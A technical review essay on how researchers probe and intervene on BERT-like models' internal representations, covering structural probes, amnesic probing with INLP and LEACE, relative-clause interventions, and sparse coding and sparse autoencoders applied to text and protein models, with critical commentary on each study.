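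Durrani and colleagues also removed either the top or the bottom six layers from each model and measured its performance on three tasks. On the large inference dataset, removing the bottom layers lowered BERT's score from 84.0 to 78.4 and RoBERTa's from 86.4 to 61.6. They attribute the difference to redundancy in BERT, whose upper layers still contain the grammatical information that RoBERTa has only in its lower layers. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Without the bottom layers, the seventh layer receives input straight from the embedding layer, which never happened in pre-training, and this change may hurt RoBERTa more for reasons unrelated to grammar.

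## Directions that carry syntax, number and word sense

Information spread over hundreds of hidden dimensions may lie along just a few directions, because a single direction can combine all 768 dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021) tested this in BERT-base in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. They trained a matrix that reduces each word's vector to *d* numbers, together with a small neural network that predicts a label from those numbers. They then looked for the smallest *d* that kept accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best.

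Hernandez and Andreas needed 4 directions to predict part-of-speech tags in the embedding layer and 10 in layer 12. They needed 5 or 6 to predict the type of grammatical link between two words, such as subject or object. In a control task with random tags, they needed between 26 and 256 directions and still got lower accuracy, so the small numbers aren't a general property of BERT's vectors.

They also tried keeping whole hidden dimensions instead of directions. For part-of-speech tags, they could reduce the 768 dimensions to 512 without much loss. This exaggerates the difference between dimensions and directions, because they set dimensions to zero without retraining the probe, and the retrained probes in the previous section did well with far fewer dimensions. Still, the Gaussian probe used 50 dimensions for a single feature, several times the number of directions needed here for all the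 tags together.

A few directions and all their combinations form a subspace.

### Distances that follow the parse tree

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" is 1 away from "chase" and 2 away from "cats".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in BERT's vectors. Their structural probe is a matrix *B*, the same for all sentences, that transforms the vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ of two words. The predicted tree distance is

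‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

where ‖ ‖² means squaring each number in the list and adding up the results. Using sentences that people had parsed, they chose the *B* that minimises

Σ (1/*n*²) Σ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

The first sum runs over sentences and the second over pairs of words, *n* is the number of words in the sentence, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the true tree distance.

Suppose each vector had three numbers, with (1, 0, 4) for "dogs", (0, 0, 0) for "chase" and (0, 1, 4) for "cats". Let *B* keep the first two numbers and drop the third.

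| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before *B* | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two nouns are closest before the transformation because the third number separates nouns from verbs. After the transformation, the squared distances between words match their distances in the tree, and connecting the words by the shortest links recovers the tree.

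Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, explain why the distances have to be squared. In "dogs chase cats daily", the verb has three dependents. For ordinary distances to match the tree, the verb would have to lie halfway between every two of them, which is impossible. With squared distances, each link can have unit length and its own direction at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. A tree of *n* words fits exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions this way. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen directions also approximately fit the tree, because they are almost at right angles to one another.

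Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for BERT and for ELMo, an older model, but not for their baselines, which included word vectors that ignore context and simple ways of mixing in the surrounding words. They used baselines to check whether the matrix had learned to parse by itself, since they trained the probe on parse trees. If it could do so without relying on syntax in the model's vectors, it should have worked on the baselines too.

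The match is approximate. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the same work, gives examples from BERT-large in which a subject stays close to its verb even with several other nouns in between. But the recovered trees contain errors that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link varies by type, from about 1.2 for adverbial clauses to 2.5 for passive auxiliaries, although the tree distance is always 1. They suggest that BERT encodes something quantitative beyond the parse tree, but the probe may just fit some types of link worse than others.

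Hernandez and Andreas needed 13 to 20 directions to predict which word another word depends on, more than they needed to predict the type of link. The small number is weak evidence about syntax in this case, because a control task with arbitrary links needed only 7 to 12.

### Senses of a word

Coenen and colleagues also studied how BERT's vectors separate the senses of a word. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed distinct clusters for three meanings, and within one cluster a vector's position varied with the number of people who died.

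To measure the separation, they took a corpus in which people had marked word senses and averaged BERT-base's vectors for each sense. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest average. This method achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense, which ignores context.

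Next, they trained a matrix, much like the structural probe, to bring occurrences of the same sense closer together and push different senses apart. They compared it with random matrices of the same size:

| Dimensions after the transformation | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| 128 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 61.0% |

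Coenen and colleagues conclude that sense information may lie in a smaller subspace, since 128 dimensions work as well as 768. But a random matrix with 128 dimensions loses only about a point, because random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors. The trained matrix is modestly better at every size, so some directions carry more information about sense than others.

They also propose that sense and syntax occupy separate subspaces, which would explain how one vector's position can reflect both. As evidence, they multiply the sense matrix by the structural probe's matrix. The singular values of the product, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in its main directions, fall to zero faster than those of either matrix alone. If the two subspaces were at right angles, the product would be close to zero. The proposal is plausible, but this evidence is only suggestive,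 because the singular values can also fall faster when the subspaces are the same. For example, if both matrices were identical, with singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the product of one with the other's transpose would have singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01.

Coenen and colleagues also tested how context affects the sense vectors. They took about 25,000 pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The share of last-layer vectors that were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.4% in the separate sentences to 8.2% in the joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. The vectors therefore pick up some meaning from another use of the word, even when the two uses are unrelated.

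### Removing a property by projection

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property from BERT and measured how its word predictions changed, to test whether BERT uses that property to make them.

To remove what a vector *h* contains along a direction *w*, one subtracts its projection:

new *h* = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Take the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the two tokens from the introduction, (2, −1, 0.5) and (2, 3, −1.5). The direction has length 1, and the first token's activation along it is 1.6, so the new vector is

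(2, −1, 0.5) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.04, −1, −0.78)

Its activation is now 0.6 × 1.04 + 0.8 × (−0.78) = 0. The second token's activation was already 0, so its vector stays the same. A probe that relies on this direction can no longer distinguish the two tokens, but the second numbers in their vectors are still −1 and 3, so a new probe could use those instead.

One projection is therefore often not enough. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats the process on what is left. They stopped when a classifier was at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most frequent label.

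They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base and passed the altered vectors on to the part of the model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before removal, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of masked words correctly. Afterwards, its accuracy was:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
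| Dependency labels (subject, object and so on) | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The result for dependency labels is uninformative because the procedure removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, which left nothing in either condition. The result for the 12 broad word classes is much more convincing, because random removal hardly affected accuracy.

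Removing information about broad word classes affected function words most. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a". This is probably because identifying a missing word as a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while identifying it as a noun leaves thousands.

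A probe detected the start and end of phrases with 83% to 86% accuracy, but removing this information from the last layer made almost no difference. Removing it from the middle layers had more effect, so BERT may have used it earlier. Removing information about broad word classes did the most damage in the last layer and around layer 3, although a probe could identify the class of a masked word accurately only towards the last layers.

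### Removing fewer directions

The more directions INLP removes, the more unrelated information it is likely to destroy. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove only one direction per label. That is 41 directions for dependency labels and 45 or 12 for parts of speech.

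For each label, mean projection takes the average vector of the words with that label, subtracts the average vector of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE also uses the labels to choose its subspace, but it provably removes all linear information about them. The table gives the accuracy on masked words after each method, followed by a slash and the accuracy after removing random directions instead. The accuracy before any removal was 57.0%.

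| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 17.0 / 9.2% | 13.9 / 4.7% | 33.3 / 54.3% |
| Mean projection | 44.6 / 56.7% | 34.2 / 56.7% | 48.6 / 56.9% |
| LEACE | 48.2 / 56.5% | 37.6 / 56.6% | 50.4 / 56.7% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or the 45 tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore could not reproduce the earlier finding for the 45 tags. They attribute the difference to chance in training the classifiers, which affects how many rounds INLP needs. The newer methods show a clear effect for all three properties, but a much smaller one than INLP had suggested. Most of the results come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar numbers in the runs they repeated.

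The random control still isn't entirely fair, because it removes the same number of directions but changes the vectors less. The cosine similarity between old and new vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, was 0.78 to 0.88 after mean projection and 0.97 to 0.99 after random removal. Some of the damage may therefore come from the size of the change rather than the loss of grammatical information. A better control would remove directions that have nothing to do with grammar but change the vectors just as much.

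LEACE's guarantee doesn't fully hold on new text either. After LEACE removed dependency labels, a linear probe still predicted 26% of them correctly for masked words, compared with 11% for always guessing the most frequent label. So the drop in accuracy could also understate how much BERT relies on these labels.

### Number in nouns and verbs

Subject–verb agreement tests a model's use of grammatical number more specifically than general word prediction, which draws on many properties at once. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia sentences with a masked verb, similar to "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies". BERT-base succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go".

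They used INLP to remove number from one layer at a time, either from the subject noun or from the masked verb. Accuracy on the agreement task fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number removed from the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number removed from the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

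Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point, except in layer 0, where it fell by 6 points for nouns and 3 for masked verbs. The noun's grammatical number thus matters up to about layer 8, and from layer 9 on BERT relies on the information about number that has reached the masked position.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between tokens to find out how the noun's grammatical number reaches the masked verb. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun over several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points at most. When they stopped every token from attending to the noun in layers 2 to 8, accuracy fell by up to 40 points. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

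Nouns and verbs have separate directions for number. Removing the verb directions from a noun did not hurt performance, and neither did removing the noun directions from a masked verb. In the first six layers, the directions that probes found for nouns and for visible verbs were roughly opposite, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may contribute to the pattern in the early layers, since a word like "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb. Spelling could also contribute, because the ending "-s" marks plural nouns but singular verbs.

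This separation may also help explain why Antverg and Belinkov found number much harder to change than tense. If they computed their averages over nouns and verbs together, the two directions would partly cancel.

Hernandez and Andreas found a similar separation in the last layer with far fewer directions. They removed either the 3-dimensional subspace that distinguishes forms of verbs or the 4-dimensional one that distinguishes forms of nouns. Without the verb subspace, BERT was worse at choosing between "is" and "are" but could still choose between "author" and "authors" to match a given verb. Removing the noun subspace had the opposite effect. BERT still predicted nouns and verbs in the right places. With the verb subspace removed, the total probability of verbs in the verb's position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. The test was small, with just 39 sentence patterns, but it shows that removing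 under 1% of a layer's dimensions can have a very specific effect.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of removing it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with relative clauses in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as part of the clause, it should tend to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

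They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside. They trained on sentences with only past-tense verbs to keep information about singular and plural verb forms out of these directions. They then altered the masked verb's vector so that its activation along each of the eight directions indicated "inside" or "outside". This meant multiplying each activation by 4 and reversing its sign if necessary. For example, if positive values mean "inside", an activation of 1.6 becomes −6.4 to move the verb outside or 6.4 to move it further inside.

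In BERT-base, this change influenced agreement as expected only in layers 5 to 8. In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, BERT gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8% before the change. Moving the verb "inside" the clause raised that probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Moving it "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but BERT was already right in most of these sentences.

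Moving the verb outside lowered the error by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any disturbance that makes BERT less certain would also reduce the error in sentences selected this way.

The controls support the main result. Agreement didn't change significantly when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and random subspaces produced only small changes that didn't fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected agreement in other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to encode relative clauses partly as a general category. In BERT-large, the effect appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24.

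### Readable properties and used properties

Probes could tell whether a word was inside a relative clause in every layer of BERT-base, but changing this information affected agreement as expected in only four. Elazar and colleagues likewise found no correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how much its removal harms word prediction, although six properties are too few to establish this firmly. The evidence that BERT uses a property therefore has to come from interventions:

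| Property | Readable with a probe | Evidence that BERT uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Yes | Strong: shifting a few dimensions often changes the predicted tense |
| Number | Yes | Strong, with separate directions for nouns and verbs |
| Inside or outside a relative clause | Yes, in all layers | Good for the middle layers |
| Broad word class | Yes | Good, especially for function words |
| Detailed part-of-speech tags, dependency labels | Yes | Moderate: clear with mean projection and LEACE, inconsistent with INLP |
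| Start and end of phrases | Yes | Weak in the last layer |
| Distance in the parse tree | Approximately | Hewitt and Manning did not test it |
| Word sense | Partly | Coenen and colleagues did not test it |

The results for dependency labels don't settle whether BERT uses the distances that the structural probe finds. A dependency label gives a word's role, such as subject, while the distances describe how all the words in a sentence are connected.

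Positive results are also more informative than negative ones. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that their method uses linear classifiers to find directions, but BERT's layers are nonlinear, so a property may influence the predictions in a way the intervention misses.

Even if BERT uses a property, it may not use the directions that a particular probe finds. Lasri and colleagues trained a single linear probe on nouns and verbs together, and it identified almost perfectly whether each was singular or plural. Removing the probe's directions from the subject noun harmed agreement, but removing them from the masked verb had little effect, although BERT relies on number there too.

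## Sparse coding: word senses, sentence patterns and long-range patterns

Sparse coding finds directions without the labelled examples that all the directions described so far came from. It learns a large set of directions such that every vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is strong and decide what it represents.

Earlier work had applied sparse coding to word vectors that ignore context. For example, the vector for "apple" contained 0.16 of a direction for fruit and 0.22 of a direction for mobile phones and IT. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the idea to BERT-base, where a word's mixture of directions can change with the sentence. They call the learned directions transformer factors.

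### Learning the factors

For a token's vector *x*, sparse coding assumes that

*x* = Φ*α* + *ε*

The columns of Φ, the dictionary, are the factors. The list *α* holds a coefficient for each factor, which is the factor's activation for this token, and *ε* is a small remainder. Coefficients can't be negative, and most should be zero. The dictionary usually has more factors than the vectors have dimensions, so many different sums can produce the same vector. To choose among them, the method looks for the *α* that minimises

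½ ‖*x* − Φ*α*‖² + λ Σ *α*

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises large coefficients.

Suppose vectors had two numbers and the dictionary had three factors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first factor plus 1.6 times the second, and also 2 times the third. The coefficients add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the third factor alone. With λ = 0.27, the value Yun and colleagues chose, the best coefficient is 1.73 instead of 2, because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero.

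Yun and colleagues learned the dictionary by alternating between two steps. They computed the coefficients for 200 vectors at a time with the dictionary fixed, then fixed the coefficients and adjusted the factors slightly to reduce the error. They limited each factor to a length of at most 1, because longer factors would have allowed smaller coefficients and so avoided the penalty. Repeating the two steps 200,000 times took about two days on one graphics card.

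They also gave frequent words less weight so that every word in the vocabulary would contribute equally. The weight of a word that occurs *f* times is 1/√*f*. For a word with 10,000 occurrences, each squared error then counts 1/10,000 as much, and all its occurrences together count about as much as a word that occurs once. (The printed formula applies the weights to the reconstruction alone, where the sizes of the matrices don't match. Applying them to the error fits the stated aim.)

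All layers share one dictionary. Since each block adds its output to its input, a factor that appears in layer 3 may still be present in layer 9. To find where a factor is strongest, Yun and colleagues scored its importance in each layer by averaging its 1,000 largest coefficients there. The scores change smoothly from layer to layer. Some factors peak early and fade slowly, while others build up towards the higher layers. Individual hidden dimensions showed no such pattern.

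The scores also depend on the length of BERT's vectors. If the vectors in one layer were twice as long as those in the other layers, most coefficients there would be about twice as large, and many factors would seem to peak in that layer. Yun and colleagues don't describe any correction for this.

### Word senses in the lower layers

Yun and colleagues report that factors with an early peak usually correspond to one meaning of one word. Their main example is factor 30, which responds to "left". In layer 0, its strongest activations include left hands, the left wing of a party and people who left a place. By layer 2, most of them are forms of the verb "leave", and by layer 4 all of them are.

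They checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which people had marked the part of speech of every word. In layer 0, the factor's average activation was the same for "left" as a verb and for its other uses. In layer 4, the activations for the two groups barely overlapped. A logistic regression using only this activation identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5. A BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3, and a simpler tagger scored 94.1.

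Without any labels, sparse coding found a direction in layer 4 that separates the verb "left" from the word's other uses almost perfectly. Yun and colleagues also conclude that this factor distinguishes the uses better than two taggers trained on labelled data, but that overstates the result. The lead of 0.2 points is negligible, and the logistic regression also learned from labelled data. It only had to set a threshold for one word, while the taggers had to handle every word and every tag.

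It is less clear that the direction represents a word sense. The test only distinguishes verbs from other parts of speech, and the verb "leave" has several senses. Yun and colleagues label the direction "leaving, exiting", but their strongest examples in layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son and a government that left thousands unemployed.

Other factors fit their definitions less well. Factor 33 is supposed to represent "light" as a noun, the thing that makes objects visible, but its examples include a light-brown Volkswagen and a light-industrial building. Factor 16 is supposed to represent "Park" as a person's name, but its examples include the band Linkin Park and guests at a theme park as well as people called Park.

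### Sentence patterns

Most factors that peak after layer 6 respond to longer patterns. For ten of them, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest activations in each of four layers and counted how many fitted their description of the pattern:

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
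| 86 | Consecutive years, as in names of football seasons | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| 195 | List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | Person introduced by profession and name | 15.5% | 99% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 225 | US place written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| 50 | Doing or making something again | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 42 | Something unfortunate happens | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
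| 193 | Time span in years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 102 | African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Factor 13 shows how such a pattern can develop. In layer 4, it responds to numbers in brackets, such as the issue number of a journal. In layer 6, it responds to the names of actors in brackets after their roles. From layer 8 on, most of its strongest activations come from unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". No standard tag set has a category for unit conversions, so a probe trained on standard tags could not have found this factor.

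The percentages measure how uniform the strongest activations are, but not how many unit conversions in the corpus activate factor 13. A factor that responded to only one in ten conversions could reach 100%. The activations also aren't all independent. The 15 published examples for factor 50 come from only 10 passages, and 6 of the 15 for African names mention the same man, Mwanga.

Yun and colleagues tested one factor more thoroughly by editing a sentence. Factor 35 responds to what they call consecutive adjectives, as in a review that describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They measured its activation in layer 8 for several versions:

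| Version of the text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence that praises a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Several adjectives removed, leaving "thrilling and sometimes downright silly" | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by a token for unknown words | 5.3 |
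| Unrelated sentence about a game | 0.0 |

They take the results as confirmation of the pattern, but the pattern seems more complicated. Neutral adjectives lower the activation more than shortening the list does, even though they keep the list at its full length. Factor 35 therefore seems to respond to evaluative language as well as to a series of adjectives. Most of its strongest examples are quotations from reviews, and so is the new sentence about the book. The factor may therefore represent a composite concept, something like "a critic's verdict in several adjectives". One could separate the parts by testing a list of neutral adjectives in a text that isn't a review, such as a description of a rock sample.

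### Long-range patterns

Some late factors respond to patterns that extend over a whole passage. To find which words contribute, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for explaining predictions. LIME replaces random words in the passage with the unknown-word token and records the factor's activation each time. It then fits a linear model that gives each word a weight, positive if the word raises the activation.

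The researchers call factor 297 a repetition detector. One of its strongest examples repeats the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head", and another repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times. The repeated words differ between passages, so the factor appears to respond to repetition rather than to any particular topic.

Yun and colleagues write that all of the strongest examples contain an obvious repetitive structure, but only some of the examples they publish do. Some are lists of almost identical titles. Others are ordinary plot summaries that mention a character's name several times, as most plot summaries do. It is hard to tell how specific the factor is without knowing how often randomly chosen passages repeat words to the same degree. A direct test would replace the second occurrence of a phrase with a paraphrase and check whether the activation falls.

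Factor 322 responds to the beginning of a biography. LIME gives high weights to the date of birth, names, family relations and career, and Yun and colleagues conclude that the factor combines these details into one larger pattern. LIME can't establish that, because it fits a linear model, which only adds up the effects of separate words. It would give the words similar weights whether the factor needs all four details together or responds a little to each. Removing the details in different combinations would distinguish these two cases.

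### Problems with the three levels

The importance score only separates early factors from late ones. The curves for sentence patterns and long-range patterns look alike, so Yun and colleagues had to read the examples and assign each late factor to a level by hand. They don't report whether a second reader would have assigned the factors the same way.

Several of their assignments don't match the definitions of the levels:

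| Factor and label | Level | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| 47, plants | Word sense | Trees and other plants, so a class of words instead of one sense of a word |
| 24, male name | Sentence pattern | Mostly names with an initial or "jr.", but also the Latin names of a fungus and a dinosaur |
| 51, possessive *'s* | Sentence pattern | A single word ending |
| 99, past tense | Sentence pattern | Magazines, critics and companies that ranked, praised or released something |
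| 102, African names | Sentence pattern | Names of people and places |
| 386, war | Long-range pattern | Passages of military history |
| 170, music production | Long-range pattern | Passages about pop songs, videos and tours |

African names and plants are both semantic classes whose members a reader can usually recognise from the word alone, but they belong to different levels. African names already make up 99% of factor 102's strongest activations in layer 4, so detecting them doesn't require late layers. War is a topic, and a few words such as "battalion" are enough to identify it, without any relation between distant parts of the text.

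The levels mix up three properties of a factor: the depth at which it peaks, the amount of context it needs, and the kind of thing it responds to. These properties often go together, as they do for unit conversions, but not always. Describing each property separately would avoid confusing them. African names, for example, would be a semantic class that needs little context and peaks late.

Some of the labels are also too broad. Factor 99 is labelled "past tense", but every published example has a critic, a publication or a company as its subject, and none is an ordinary sentence such as "the dog barked". The factor is probably much narrower than the directions that probes find for tense.

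### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem for every vector. A sparse autoencoder replaces this with a small neural network that computes all the coefficients at once:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc), *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here *z* corresponds to *α*, and the directions in *W*_dec correspond to the factors. Training adjusts both matrices so that the reconstruction *x̂* is close to *x*. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero, often by keeping only the *k* largest.

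In the example with three factors, an encoder could take the dot product of (1.2, 1.6) with each factor, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If it keeps only the largest, it returns 2 times the third factor, which reconstructs the vector exactly and avoids the shrinkage to 1.73. This method doesn't always find the best combination of factors. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a shared encoder can do worse than a separate search for each vector.

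Most of these studies concern models that predict the next word. An early one, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reports that the learned directions, usually called features, were easier to interpret than those found by comparable methods.

### Features in sentence encoders

Sparse autoencoders trained on the token vectors of BERT, RoBERTa or ModernBERT seem to be rare. Most sparse autoencoder studies of text encoders examine models that turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector, often for search. That vector doesn't show which word a feature belongs to, so these studies can find topics and sentence types but can't repeat the test with "left".

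*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to one of these models, e5-large-v2, using 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The autoencoder expands each vector of 1,024 numbers into 12,288 features and explains more than 92% of the variance. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the features, which include entities, topics and structural patterns. The median feature is active in roughly 38 sentences, or about one in 100,000. Features this rare can be very specific, but there are few examples to check their labels against.

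*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) checked its features more carefully. It trained autoencoders on the vectors that SimLM, a text-retrieval model, produces for 8.8 million web passages and 500,000 search queries. The autoencoders had 32 features for every number in a vector. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", followed by much weaker ones for income and for the period's culture and fashion.

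To test whether a feature has a consistent meaning, the researchers gave a language model nine passages that strongly activate the feature and one random passage that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model was right 86% of the time when about 32 features were active per passage and 76% with 128, compared with 10% for guessing. The 32-feature setting had the clearest features but gave the least accurate reconstructions of SimLM's vectors. The score for ranking a relevant passage near the top was 0.411 with the original vectors, 0.328 with reconstructions from 32 features and 0.371 with 128.

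People then saw the labels of a passage's active features and tried to pick that passage out of ten. They succeeded in 94% of 600 cases. Both this task and the odd-one-out test used random passages as alternatives, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to choose correctly. People also saw the labels together, so one good label could make up for several poor ones. A test with ten passages about household finances in different decades would show whether the labels' finer details are right.

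Park and colleagues also asked people to predict which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query. In the most informative cases, SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and missed a relevant one, so someone relying on common sense would tend to choose wrongly. People who saw the feature labels predicted the ranking correctly in 92% of these cases, which suggests that the labels reveal something about how SimLM compares texts.

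*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) applies such features to BGE, another retrieval model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes the features for language identity from the vectors of multilingual-e5 so that a search can find matching texts in other languages.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and Ye, 2024) sorts features in a way that would also suit BERT. Using large language model embeddings of more than 420,000 computer science and astronomy abstracts, it identifies families of related features that range from general to specific, rather than assigning each feature to a fixed level. These families are much like the tree of clusters that Ward's method builds.

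### Features in protein models

The most thorough evaluation on a masked model comes from biology. ESM-2 is a masked language model that treats a protein, a chain of amino acids, as a text and each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with just over 10,000 features on each layer of a small version of ESM-2 with six layers and vectors of 320 numbers.

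They describe three kinds of feature. Some respond to amino acids that are close together in the chain or in the folded protein, some to an entire protein, and some to parts with a known function, such as binding sites. To check the functional features, they compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a feature as a match if its F1 score for a concept exceeded 0.5 both in the data used to select it and in separate test data.

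Ordinary recall would have unfairly penalised highly specific features. For example, one feature responds only at two positions in a type of enzyme domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is only 0.011 because it misses the domain's other positions. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature responds anywhere within it, which raises this feature's recall to 1.

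By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original hidden dimensions. The gap is smaller as a proportion, at most about a quarter of the features and one in seven of the dimensions, because there are about 32 times as many features as dimensions. The number of different concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder adds something, because the features covered 143 and the dimensions only 15.

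Simon and Zou repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No feature in this copy matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches must depend on what ESM-2 learned. But hundreds of features still matched individual amino acids, which shows that a feature can identify a token even in a model that has learned nothing. Yun and colleagues report no such control for BERT, but factor 30's preference for "left" in layer 0 might well appear in an untrained BERT, while the separation of the verb in layer 4 probably wouldn't.

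Fewer than 20% of the features across layers have a Swiss-Prot label. For the rest, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions and then use them to predict how strongly a feature would respond to other proteins. These predictions make it possible to test descriptions of features that have no human label.

Researchers have since applied the method to much larger protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder for one layer of ESMC, a model with 6 billion parameters. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active for each amino acid. Its activations for 6.8 billion proteins are publicly available, and nothing comparable seems to exist for BERT.

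### How the dictionary shapes the features

Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, and this choice affects what the features seem to represent. As a dictionary grows, one general feature can split into several specific ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. If a dictionary has features for mathematics and for algebra, the penalty on active features favors using only the algebra feature for a text about algebra. The mathematics feature then looks coherent but does not activate on some texts about mathematics.

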